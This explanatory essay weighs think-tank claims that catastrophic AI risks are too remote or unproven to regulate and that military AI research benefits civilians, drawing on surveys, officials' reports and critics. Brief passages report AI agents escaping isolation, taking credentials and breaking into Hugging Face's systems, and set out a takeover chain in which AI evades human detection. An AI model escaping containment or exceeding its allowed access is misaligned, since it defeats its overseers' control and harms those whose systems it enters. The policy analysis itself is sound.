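# Are AI risks too remote to regulate, and does military AI research benefit civilians? Two claims and their critics

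## The two claims and the terms they use

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as recognising a face or drafting a contract. Since the mid-2010s, governments have argued over how far to regulate AI and how far their armed forces should use it. In 2014, states began talks under a United Nations weapons convention about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision. The European Union adopted a general law on AI in 2024. A group of technology-policy advocates in Washington argues that fear of AI is itself harmful, and has made two linked claims.

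One claim is that the dangers of advanced AI (AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work) are too distant or too speculative to justify rules today. In December 2015, Robert Atkinson, then president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, argued that fully autonomous machines were "more like a century than a decade" away and that worrying about them was premature. The technology site Gizmodo quoted the passage.

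The other claim is that nobody should resist military AI research, because its results spread into civilian life. Joshua New of the Center for Data Innovation, a research centre within ITIF, made this case in 2018 in *Fighting Military AI Research Undermines Social and Economic Progress*. He described the defence agencies' work as "research that will have broad social and economic benefits beyond just defense applications".

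### Who makes the claims

Atkinson founded ITIF in 2006 and led it for twenty years. Daniel Castro, who had run the Center for Data Innovation, took over as president in May 2026 (ITIF 2026). ITIF is a nonpartisan, tax-exempt nonprofit. Its staff write reports, testify, brief officials and comment in the press, mainly to inform policymakers. ITIF analyst Hodan Omaar submitted a statement to the US Senate's closed-door forum on AI "doomsday scenarios" in December 2023.

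ITIF says in its statement of principles that innovation is almost always a force for good and that public policy should almost always err on the side of spurring it. Readers should know about this leaning, but it doesn't determine whether any particular argument is sound.

ITIF is funded by corporations, charitable foundations and individuals. Its *Our Supporters* page lists donors who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. Most of the roughly sixty entries are companies and trade associations, including Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Boeing, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and SpaceX. The list also includes five foundations and one anonymous donor. ITIF says that it keeps its editorial independence, and its donors do not share a single view of AI risk. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, was a target of Atkinson's 2015 criticism, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in 2026 for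 companies to slow the pace of frontier development.

The Center for Data Innovation has staff in Washington, London and Brussels and works on data, AI and related technologies. Its page *About the Center* describes its supporters in the same general terms as its parent does. The two claims therefore come from one institution, and partly from the same people, since Atkinson thanked Castro and New for their help with his 2016 report on AI.

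### The claim about distance

Nobody at ITIF has set out the argument in steps, and no single text contains all of it. The version below combines several texts.

1. The danger is distant. AI capable of causing a catastrophe will not exist for decades, if it ever does.
2. The technology's final form is unknown, so nobody can yet design rules that would fit it.
3. Rules cost something now, and so does alarm. Both slow a technology that is already doing good.
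4. There will be time to act later, when the danger is closer and people understand it better.

The conclusion is that governments should not, for now, make rules aimed at catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or human extinction. Everyday harms such as fraud or bias are a separate matter, and the same advocates often accept that existing law should deal with them.

Atkinson's remark about a century supports the premise that AI risks are distant, but it is about worry rather than law. The next year, in *"It's Going to Kill Us!" and Other Myths*, Atkinson (2016) asked governments to follow what he called the innovation principle, which meant assuming that AI will be fundamentally good and addressing its risks "if and when they arise". He contrasted this with the precautionary principle, the view that scientific uncertainty about a serious harm is no reason to postpone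 preventing it. He argued most fully in the same report that slower AI would mean slower growth in income per head, slower progress in health care and the environment, and smaller improvements in the quality of many goods and services.

Other writers rely more on uncertainty about AI than on the remoteness of its risks. *Why AI Overregulation Could Kill the World's Next Tech Revolution*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argues that AI's trajectory is still too uncertain for anyone to design a comprehensive framework that works without stifling the industry. In *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios*, her statement to the Senate forum, Omaar (2023) wrote that some experts warn of advanced AI while others dismiss the warnings. Because policymakers cannot know which group is right, she argued, they will have to contend with the potential risks.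 She proposed an institute to watch for such systems and prepare a response. Uncertainty alone therefore does not settle whether to hold off or start preparing.

The premise that there will be time later gets the least defence of the four. It takes up half a sentence in a commentary on the Fox News site, which said that existential threats were not yet an immediate concern and that "assumedly" people would have learned more about safeguards by the time they were. The premise may be true, but it is a forecast that people will learn to control the danger before it arrives, and they may not. A danger fifty years off leaves ample time if the safeguards take ten years to develop, but too little if they take sixty.

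So refuting one premise does not refute them all. Showing that advanced AI is near would refute the first and weaken the last, but the points about uncertainty and cost would remain. ITIF's own argument has shifted from distance to uncertainty. In the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026), Castro wrote that the present limits of AI do not mean that superintelligence is impossible or distant. He objected instead that there is no empirical basis for putting a number on the chance of extinction. ITIF's *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation, Competitiveness* (2026), a statement against a bill in Congress to ban superintelligence, does not argue that superintelligence is distant either. In it, Castro complained that the bill rested largely on predictions about what AI might become.

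These writers' objections depend on whether regulation applies before or after harm. Rules in advance, which lawyers call *ex ante* regulation, impose duties before any harm has occurred, such as testing a product, reporting on it or obtaining a licence. Remedies after harm, or *ex post* regulation, are liability, enforcement or new law that follows a demonstrated harm. Most countries use both for medicines. A drug company must run trials before it may sell a pill, and a patient injured by the pill can still sue.

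The Latin terms don't divide AI rules neatly, because a rule can come after one harm and before another. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) called for legal oversight of how companies conduct their research, so that duties would apply before a model reaches the public. This would be a rule in advance, but MacCarthy and Beier proposed it because experiments with unreleased models had already led to cyberattacks on the AI company Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The proposal therefore responds to demonstrated harm from cyberattacks, but comes before any catastrophe.

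Rules in advance also range in strictness from a duty to report incidents to an outright ban. Castro (2025), in *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake*, rejected a ban but favoured incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems. Those audits would be rules in advance too if a law required them before anything had gone wrong. So the two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest, and a successful argument against a ban may not apply to a reporting duty.

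### The claim about military research

New's article is short and nearly all of the reasoning is on the page. In steps:

1. Defence research has produced technologies that civilians now use widely. New's examples are the internet, GPS and smartphones.
2. Military AI research will do the same.
3. Opposition to military AI slows that research.
4. So opposition harms the public.

The premise about opposition needs explaining, since most campaigners ask only for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, not an end to research. A self-driving car and a military drone both need software to navigate and to interpret what a camera sees, and New argued that people who fear the drone will grow wary of research on that shared software. Technology with both civilian and military uses is usually called dual-use, but the term doesn't specify which way the technology will move. Vision software may pass from a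 Pentagon-funded project into cars, or from a car maker's project into drones.

New also mentioned that China and Russia were developing autonomous systems, but did not base the argument on this. Whether the claim about civilian benefits is true does not depend on the strength of the security argument.

"Research" in this argument covers activities that economists distinguish. Basic research seeks new knowledge with no particular use in view. Applied research seeks knowledge for a stated practical end. Development turns the result into something that works, and procurement is the purchase of finished equipment or services. New's examples span several of these categories. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, had a programme towards the basic end that tried to give machines common sense, such as the understanding that solid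 objects cannot pass through one another. Its Explainable AI programme, to which it allocated $75 million in 2017, was closer to applied research and sought machine-learning techniques whose decisions people could follow. New's only example of opposition having an effect was Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to develop software for analysing drone video, which Google chose not to renew after a backlash. Because Maven was development for a single customer, Google's withdrawal is weak evidence that protest slows the more open-ended work on which most of the promised civilian benefits depend.

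A military that procures a new device in quantity, at a price no one else would pay, can keep its makers in business until they learn to produce it cheaply. The Week's *Our fear of killer robots might doom us all* credits military "R&D and purchases" with spurring on computers, airplanes, nuclear power and the internet, without separating their effects. If the purchases were responsible for much of that progress, these cases are weaker evidence of what a research grant will achieve.

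New had in mind what economists call a spillover, which is a benefit from research that reaches people who neither paid for it nor were its intended users. Drivers who use GPS benefit from a spillover, since the US military built the system for its own navigation. Tracing a technology back to its source is enough to show that a spillover happened, but it is much harder to show that the public would have been worse off without the military programme, because that requires saying what would have happened instead.

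Suppose a defence agency pays for a method of reading medical scans, and hospitals start using it in 2030 and gain $1 billion a year. Suppose too that a private company would have had the same method ready by 2033. Hospitals using the method in 2040 are still using a product of defence research, but the agency added only the three years of earlier use, worth $3 billion, minus the value of whatever the same scientists would have achieved on other work. If no one else would have developed the method, the agency can take credit for nearly all the gains.

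New's list of past successes establishes the spillovers but doesn't address the alternative of civilian funding. *Our fear of killer robots might doom us all*, however, grants that civilian spending could in theory replace much of the military money, but doubts that Congress would provide it. That doubt is more about American politics than about technology, and it makes the argument depend on how legislators behave.

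### What joins the claims

Atkinson and New both say that when frightening stories about AI reach the public and its representatives, support for research falls and its benefits arrive late or never. In 2015 Atkinson warned that a continued campaign against AI could "dry up funding", and a month later he said that doomsday scenarios spook policymakers and the public. New blamed a campaign film about killer drones and, in the same sentence, pundits who fret about "runaway AI".

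By then, ITIF had already grouped the two fears together. Each year it gave a mock prize, the Luddite Award, to those it thought had done most to obstruct technology. The award was named after the English machine-breakers of the early nineteenth century. When ITIF (2015) announced ten nominees, it listed people warning of an AI apocalypse first and advocates of a ban on "killer robots" second, ahead of states that restricted automatic licence-plate readers. The people warning of an AI apocalypse won the public vote with 27 per cent, according to ITIF (2016).

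Two of the scientists concerned replied within days. They were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology. In *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, Russell and Tegmark (2015) pointed out that AI had attracted more investment than ever during the two years in which the debate about its dangers intensified, including a billion-dollar commitment to the newly founded OpenAI. This counts against any prediction of a general collapse in funding. It does not show that alarm did no harm to funding, since investment might have grown faster without it, and private investment is a poor guide to how much money Congress will give a defence agency.

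Atkinson also wrote that only money for enabling AI was at risk, not money for learning how to control it. This suggests he feared, in part, a change in what research is for. Yet in the 2016 report he asked governments for significantly more research funding, some of it to make AI safer, more secure and more transparent. Russell and Tegmark also wanted safety research, but they disagreed with him about whether discussing the danger in public helps fund that work or jeopardizes it.

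## The case that advanced AI is too far off to regulate

In ITIF's December 2015 report on its Luddite nominees, Atkinson gave his reason for placing autonomous machines a century away. He wrote that people were rightly amazed by thermostats that learn and by Watson, the IBM computer that had won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* But to think such devices would become smart enough to take over the world was "to misunderstand what AI is and where it stands today". Raw Story's *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'* (2015) reproduced the passage. Atkinson's example of the fear was Skynet, the military computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. He left open whether machines would ever become fully autonomous, but thought it beyond debate that this was "a long, long way off".

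If the danger is a century off, the argument goes, worrying about it today makes no one safer, and any harm the worry does is needless. Atkinson expected it to reduce research funding. In a line quoted in The Kurzweil Library's *AI 'alarmists' nominated for 2015 'Luddite Award'*, he suggested that no legislator would want to be known as "the godfather of the technology that destroyed the human race". When ITIF announced the result of the vote, he added that Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking were not Luddites, and that hardly anyone invested more in AI, including safety research, than Musk did. He objected to the effect of their warnings on other people's support for AI.

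### Atkinson's reasons in 2016

Six months later, in "It's Going to Kill Us!", Atkinson described five myths about AI, which were that it would take our jobs, make us stupid, take away our privacy, lead to bias and, finally, exterminate us. He wrote that we would be lucky if machines became smart enough "to make us a sandwich".

He argued in part that computer chips were no longer improving as fast as they had, and that progress was "relatively modest" outside deep learning, the technique of training large networks of simple units on data. But the exception for deep learning was a large one, since the language models that revived the debate in 2023 came from that technique. He also borrowed the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks's point that people infer a machine's general competence from its performance on one task. Someone who sees a machine label photographs well assumes that it understands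 them as a person would, and so overrates what it can do next. This warning is sound but limited.

Atkinson also gave a reason that does not depend on when advanced AI arrives. Even if people could build machines with human-level intelligence, he argued, the machines would stay under human control, because "we would never build them unless they are largely safe". He compared them with any other technology on the market. That comparison works for products whose faults show up before sale or harm the buyer, but it is weaker when the maker cannot tell beforehand whether a product is safe, or when most of the harm would fall on other people.

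He also called AI systems "no different than shovels or tractors", meaning that they are tools and do nothing until someone uses them. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, had put this more carefully the year before. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), he wrote that the popular fear was wrong because "it equates intelligence with autonomy". A program might answer any question and still never start anything on its own. That distinction is real however clever the program becomes, but it protects people only while developers keep building programs that wait for instructions. Companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

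Atkinson weighed a remote danger against the losses from slower AI described in the previous section, in income, medicine and the environment. He wanted policymakers to count both the mistakes AI would make and those it would prevent, and to judge it by whether it made fewer than people did. This is good advice for medical diagnosis, because hospitals can compare a program's missed diagnoses with a doctor's. But nobody can make that comparison for an event that has never happened and could happen only once.

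### Researchers and officials who agreed

Andrew Ng, who taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before becoming chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, came up with the best-known version of the argument. In Splinter's 2015 interview *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said Mars might be crowded and polluted in a few hundred years, and people might be dying there, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

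The comparison contains two claims. One is that evil AI is very far away, "maybe hundreds of years from now, maybe thousands". Ng supported this with the example of machine translation. Computers had already processed almost every parallel English and Chinese text in existence, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, and still translated worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He inferred that human-level AI would need very different algorithms. The example was fair in 2015 but is now badly out of date.

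Ng's other claim, that nobody yet knows how to work on the problem, matters more for regulation because a rule has to require people to do something. This claim was weaker even at the time. In 2016 the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, sent the White House a list of four "shovel ready" research topics, including how to keep a learning program from resisting interruption.

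Ng told a conference that he didn't object to people starting committees to study the subject, "but I don't want to be on it" (Fortune, 2016). In a written answer that HuffPost republished as *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he complained that fears of killer AI were already leading policymakers "to misallocate resources to address a phantom" when job losses deserved their attention.

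In March 2016 the AAAI, the main American association of AI researchers, sent a one-question survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it has recognised for sustained contributions to the field. The question was when "we" would achieve superintelligence, and it quoted Bostrom's definition of the term, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Eighty fellows (41 per cent) replied, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*.

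| When will we achieve superintelligence? | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Within a decade | 0% |
| Between one decade and 25 years from now | 7.5% |
| Later than that | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni combined the bottom two rows and reported that 92 per cent of respondents thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. BioEdge quoted one respondent who wrote, "Way, way, way more than 25 years. Centuries most likely. But not never."

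The survey shows that few senior researchers in 2016 expected superintelligence soon. It shows less about how far off they thought it was, because "more than 25 years" covers both 26 years and 500. Stuart Russell, who was already warning of the danger, had chosen that answer himself, as he and Allan Dafoe disclosed in their MIT Technology Review reply, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Superintelligence is also a higher bar than AI that matches people, so the responses don't show when researchers expected human-level AI.

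The same view was common among the 161 responses that the White House received when it asked for public comment on AI that summer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, collected several of them in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). The US Chamber of Commerce wrote that fears of rogue AI rested on the mistaken idea that machines could acquire a will of their own. Sven Koenig, writing for the special interest group on AI of the ACM, a computing society, said that superhuman, broadly intelligent systems were decades away and might never arrive. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, thought doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". He also argued that officials should not speak of a known risk when nobody had quantified one.

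Scepticism about superintelligence did not always mean opposition to limits. Stephen Smith, responding for the AAAI, wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical and that false perceptions of threat should not curtail research. He also called safety research urgent and asked the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions where people could not otherwise oversee them. His example was high-speed trading, which was already a danger.

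### The White House report of October 2016

The argument became official policy in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), published by the Obama White House. The council's technology committee agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI "will not be achieved for at least decades". In the covering letter, the president's science adviser, John Holdren, and the chief technology officer, Megan Smith, said general AI was very unlikely within twenty years.

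The committee relied mostly on the history of the field. Researchers had tried for decades to extend programs built for one task into general intelligence, with little progress, and their predictions had often been too optimistic. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon forecast that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took forty. The committee acknowledged that estimates for human-level AI ranged from 2030 to centuries away. It cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers saw at least an even chance of it by 2040, only 24 years later.

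The committee therefore concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". It reasoned partly that there was plenty of time, and partly that the policies the government should adopt in the near to medium term were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. A government that makes today's systems secure and reliable acquires staff and methods that it would also need for more dangerous ones. So it can act sensibly without first deciding who is right about when those will arrive, and would lose little if the forecast of "decades" proved wrong.

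This is a better argument than Atkinson's, but it works only where the two sets of policies coincide, as they do for safety research and secure software. They differ over rules meant mainly to prevent future catastrophes, such as special duties for any model trained with a very large amount of computing power. A 2023 White House executive order used computing power as a measure of risk, an approach that Ng (2023), in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, rejected as flawed. The date of a possible catastrophe matters for such rules, because someone who thinks it may be ten years away has a much stronger reason to want them than someone who thinks it is centuries away.

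The National Science and Technology Council recommended dealing with existing risks to security, privacy and safety rather than making rules aimed at superintelligence. It also recommended funding research on longer-term capabilities "and how their challenges might be managed", and wanted officials to watch for signs that general AI was approaching. Researchers had told the White House that these signs might include a single system coping with a wide range of loosely defined tasks, such as a robot as good as a person at all routine housework; one method replacing the many that AI then used; or the solution of a specific hard problem, above all getting a program to apply what it had learned in one area to another. Obama similarly said in an interview that month that if people set benchmarks for general intelligence and watched for them over the next 30 or 50 years, future generations would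 be able to "see it coming and figure it out".

Watching for warning signs supports the weakest premise in the case for delay, that there will be time to act later. Advocates of waiting then only have to assume that some sign will appear early enough, even if the danger is not far away. Etzioni eventually took this position too. In a later article he replaced the date with "canaries", named after the birds that warned miners of gas. They included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and programs that could formulate their own learning problems. According to *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, he thought it would be too late by the time a machine passed the full Turing test, in which a judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's. Waiting for a sign therefore depends on choosing the right signs and having a response ready when one appears.

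### McGinnis on what regulators can know

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, argues against regulating AI now for existential risks, meaning those that threaten humanity's survival. He calls the case against such regulation "overwhelming" in *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022), a chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*.

McGinnis argues that an agency must be able to recognise dangerous research to stop it. In his view, existential risks from AI are neither imminent nor probable, which makes it even harder to tell which lines of research lead towards them. An agency that regulated anyway would, he says, hold back useful work without knowing whether it had stopped anything harmful.

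McGinnis also argues that if one well-functioning democracy regulates alone, it may give rogue nations the means to threaten it. A treaty would help only if states could verify that nobody was pursuing forbidden research inside other countries' borders, which is difficult and perhaps impossible. He therefore proposes that governments subsidise the development of AI that poses no existential threat, which would also build up knowledge of the dangers.

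Unlike Atkinson, McGinnis uses the remoteness of advanced AI to explain why regulators would be ignorant, as well as why they could relax. This makes his argument harder to dismiss, because even a reader who takes the danger seriously has to say what an agency should forbid. But the argument should also weaken over time, because developers and regulators will learn what dangerous systems look like as those systems get closer.

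McGinnis's points about rivals and treaties do not weaken as advanced AI gets closer. If nobody can verify a ban on research, that is as true a year before a catastrophe as a century before. Taken alone, these points are reasons never to regulate, and they depend on the assumption that a ban cannot be verified. The subsidy has a separate problem, since officials who cannot tell which research is dangerous would seem unable to tell which is safe. McGinnis could fairly answer that a wasted grant does less damage than a mistaken ban.

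### From a distant danger to an unproven one

ITIF had begun to change its emphasis by then. In February 2019 it released *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (ITIF 2019), which Castro co-wrote. He said that some policies were too focused on "hypothetical worst-case scenarios" and that "speculative concerns" should not hold AI back. This differs from saying that the danger is distant, because a speculative danger may come next year or never, while a distant one can be certain, as the death of the sun is.

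Both ideas appeared in March 2023, after an open letter called on laboratories to pause developing advanced AI. In *The Sky Is Not Falling*, Castro wrote that the letter's supporters had "no evidence" that large language models, the programs behind chatbots, posed an unprecedented existential risk. He added that "Skynet is not on the horizon", which was still a claim about timing. He warned that a pause would give China an advantage, and that the greater risk for most people was that AI would arrive too late to improve their health care or prevent accidents at work and on the road.

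Nine months later, the Senate held its forum on doomsday scenarios. Andrew Ng and ITIF's Hodan Omaar submitted statements, as did Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who had become one of the most prominent people warning about it. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Chuck Schumer's office, lists the participants.

Omaar described three ways superintelligent AI might in theory destroy humanity or permanently limit its potential. It might behave in ways its makers had not intended, a hostile state or terrorist group might misuse it, or it might upset the balance between nuclear powers by finding the weapons one side was keeping for retaliation. She compared the fear with earlier worries that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. It did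 not, and halting physics research to avoid the possibility would have been a mistake.

The comparison shows that experts can seriously discuss a catastrophe and be wrong, but it shows little about AI. Physicists could reassure the public about the collider because cosmic rays had been striking the Earth at higher energies for billions of years, but no similar record exists for machines more capable than people.

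Omaar did not put much weight on the comparison, since she immediately added that the absence of a catastrophe was no reason to ignore the risks. She proposed an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would agree on a definition of human-level AI, devise tests for it, and decide in advance whom to notify if a system passed. Companies would take part voluntarily, and whistleblowers could report to it. She said the plan did not assume that such AI was imminent. Like Obama's benchmarks, it was a way to prepare while waiting.

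Ng no longer relied on Mars. Ng told the senators that he saw no plausible path to extinction, and proposed breaking any alleged path into steps, estimating the chance of each and multiplying. His own illustration covered the next hundred years:

- a leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 1 in 1,000;
- other leading systems fail to notice it or stop it: less than 1 in 100;
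- it gains the ability to kill everyone: less than 1 in 100.

The product is 1 in 10,000,000. At that rate, Ng said, AI would cause human extinction about once in a billion years. He called the calculation hypothetical and its assumptions debatable. The result depends heavily on those assumptions. If each step had a chance of 1 in 10, the result would be 1 in 1,000. The multiplication is also valid only if the second figure is the chance that other systems fail given that the first has gone wrong. If a training method shared by all the leading companies caused the first failure, the other systems might well have the same fault, and 1 in 100 would be far too low.

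Ng's method led him to ask for more from government than he had in 2015. He wanted Congress to fund agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology to work out realistic scenarios and estimate their odds, and to require large AI platforms to be more transparent. He thought rules should apply to uses of AI, such as medical devices, and not to the underlying technology, just as nobody regulates electric motors by horsepower even though a motor can drive a blender or an armed drone.

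By December 2025, ITIF was arguing against proposals to ban superintelligence. In the Dispatch article described in the previous section, Castro contended that these proposals rested "on speculation, not evidence". ITIF's summary of the article still described AI systems as powerful tools and not autonomous threats, as Atkinson had argued in 2016, but it made this claim only about "today's" systems. It added that countries that restrict inquiry fall behind those that embrace new tools.

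### Castro's five conditions

Castro's essay of 16 September 2026 responded to warnings from people inside the industry. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, and Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, had put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, Castro questioned the basis for that figure. He argued that no AI system has ever become an autonomous, self-improving agent bent on eliminating humans, so researchers have no historical record from which to calculate how often this happens, and no model that turns present capabilities into a probability of extinction.

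He then set out what would have to happen:

1. An AI system must become vastly more capable.
2. It must acquire or develop objectives that conflict with human interests.
3. It must gain enough autonomy and access to resources.
4. People must fail to detect or contain what it does.
5. It must overcome whatever technical, institutional or physical constraints remain.

Castro acknowledged that researchers had demonstrated parts of this chain in controlled settings, but said there was little evidence that the whole chain would occur in the real world.

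None of this depends on a date, and Hagemann had made the point about unquantified risk ten years earlier. Castro is right that nobody has derived Hubinger's figure from data. But the same objection applies to Ng's 1 in 10,000,000, and it leaves Castro unable to put a low number on the risk himself. Requiring several conditions to come true doesn't by itself make the risk low. If each of five conditions had a 50 per cent chance, given the ones before, all five would come true about 3 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent each, the figure would be 59 per cent. The result depends on the probability of each condition, and Castro, consistent with his own rule, gives no figures for them.

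The links may also strengthen one another. A far more capable system would presumably be better at acquiring resources and hiding its actions. Castro answers that it might also be better at recognising dangerous actions and following constraints, and that researchers could use capable AI to find weaknesses and test safeguards, which they could not do if AI were kept weak. He concludes that the evidence does not establish that more capable AI is inevitably harder to control. This falls well short of showing that control will keep up with capability.

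Some of Castro's evidence still concerns how immature the technology is. He noted that self-driving cars work only within carefully defined conditions and that general-purpose household robots remain limited. A housework robot was one of the milestones researchers suggested to the White House in 2016. Yet Castro also wrote that AI can now perform impressive professional and scientific tasks, so anyone waiting for that milestone would have missed this progress.

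### What the Center now supports

Two days after Castro's essay, his colleague David Kertai published *AI Kill Switches Won't Solve the Rogue AI Problem* for the Center for Data Innovation. Kertai started from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which AI agents from OpenAI got past the controls meant to isolate them, reached the internet, obtained credentials and entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI publicly connected the break-in to its own systems four days later. The attack looks like a small instance of Castro's third condition and, for a time, of the fourth. OpenAI eventually contained the agents, and nothing in Kertai's account suggests that they meant to harm humanity.

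Kertai objected to one remedy, a legal requirement that companies build a switch that would let the government shut down their systems, but he did not say that such dangers were remote. Hackers would try to seize the switch, and officials might use it by mistake or act on a forged order. It would do little about models that developers have released for anyone to run. In the Hugging Face case, a switch might have stopped the agents, but OpenAI would still have had to revoke credentials and rebuild the infrastructure the agents had compromised. Kertai conceded that an emergency shutdown could be useful where officials had identified a dangerous system and switching it off would end the threat.

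The Center for Data Innovation's advice on what governments should do instead of regulating now differs from the 2015 advice that worry was premature. Castro argues that potentially catastrophic risks justify research because they are uncertain. He wants "serious investment" in security, testing, monitoring and accountability. He says governments and companies, among others, can test dangerous capabilities, improve containment, and study alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) and interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model). Governments can do this work only with public money. Atkinson asked for more public funding in 2016, but he listed safer AI as one aim of a programme to speed up development, whereas Castro presents the research as preparation for risks that may become more serious.

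ITIF has also called particular dangers real while opposing new controls. In May 2026, as AI systems got better at finding software flaws, Castro said that "the cyber threat is real" but that the only solution was for American companies to use AI in their own defence (ITIF, 2026). In the September statement against the bill to ban superintelligence, he said that advanced AI raised "real questions that policymakers should continue to take seriously".

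## The case for waiting until harm is shown

A government could accept that advanced AI may arrive within a few years and still decline to regulate it, arguing that nobody yet knows enough to write good rules. Castro's 2026 essay came close to this position, after ITIF had stopped arguing that the risks were too remote to regulate. Others have held the position longer and developed it in more detail, but they disagree about what a government should do while it waits.

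### Rules written before experience

John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, made the historical case for waiting in "AI, Society, and Democracy: Just Relax", an essay in *The Digitalist Papers* (2024), a collection on AI and governance from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. In passages that Sooran reprinted in *Cochrane’s Law*, Cochrane argued that from movable type to Twitter "nobody has ever foreseen the outcome" of a new technology, least of all its social and political consequences. He added that even with hindsight, historians cannot agree whether the industrial revolution helped or hindered democracy.

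Cochrane inferred that an agency writing rules now would aim at the wrong harms. A safety regulator in 1910 could not have written the rules for the Boeing 737 without ending air travel. Aviation became safe because people learned from each problem as it appeared. Cochrane wrote that "there has always been time to learn", and he expects AI to follow the same path.

He also argues that early rules do damage, much of it through capture, in which companies use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. His evidence comes mainly from the 1970s, when the United States deregulated airlines, trucking and telephones. He wrote that the predicted harm to consumers did not occur, and that the old rules had clearly been stifling newcomers. He thinks large technology companies now use fears about AI safety to protect themselves from start-ups and open-source developers.

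Cochrane has good reason to think social consequences are hard to predict, but rules against catastrophe don't require predicting them. People in 1800 could see that a boiler might explode, even though nobody could have said what the steam engine would do to politics. Cochrane also bases his claim that there was always time to learn on technologies whose accidents left nearly everyone alive to apply the lessons.

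One of Cochrane's own examples weakens his case for waiting. He believes that Covid-19 almost certainly came from an engineered virus, though this remains disputed. He also believes that the research needing regulation was "gain-of-function" work, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. If he is right, waiting for experience led to millions of deaths. He uses the case to show that people feared modified corn when they should have feared modified viruses. But the US government had paused funding for some gain-of-function research in 2014, so at least some officials had seen the danger.

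The argument is strongest against detailed design standards and against licences, which favour established companies because newcomers often cannot afford them. It is much weaker against incident reporting, since aviation could learn from crashes only because somebody investigated them and shared the findings. Cochrane himself wanted institutions "to detect and remedy problems as they occur", as he wrote in his conclusion, which The Volokh Conspiracy reprinted in *AI, Society, and Democracy*. Eugene Volokh, the law professor who posted it, said he was "somewhat more worried" than Cochrane.

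A sympathetic commenter on *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, agreed that governments would probably regulate AI badly, but took this as a reason to prefer an international pause on development. Officials would not have to master technical detail to impose a pause, so doubts about their competence can support a blunt rule over a subtle one. Those doubts do not show that a pause's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks, and a pause would still need the verification that McGinnis thinks may be impossible.

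### The economists' letter of July 2026

Cochrane returned to the argument when a group of economists released a statement called "We Must Act Now" on 13 July 2026. They wrote that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. This, they argued, could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, with risks such as large-scale job losses and opportunities such as higher living standards. They concluded that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand the economics of such AI and to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer it towards complementing people.

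The organisers were Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Brynjolfsson directs the lab, which had published Cochrane's essay two years earlier. The first 200 or so signatories included sixteen Nobel laureates and, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune, the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic. Within two days nearly 2,000 people had signed, including Paul Krugman on the left and Niall Ferguson on the right, according to Axios (2026).

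The statement was about the economy, and job loss was the only risk it named. The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see* listed both Bengio and Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, among the signatories, though the two disagree sharply about whether AI threatens humanity. Whether someone signed therefore does not show what they think about catastrophic risk.

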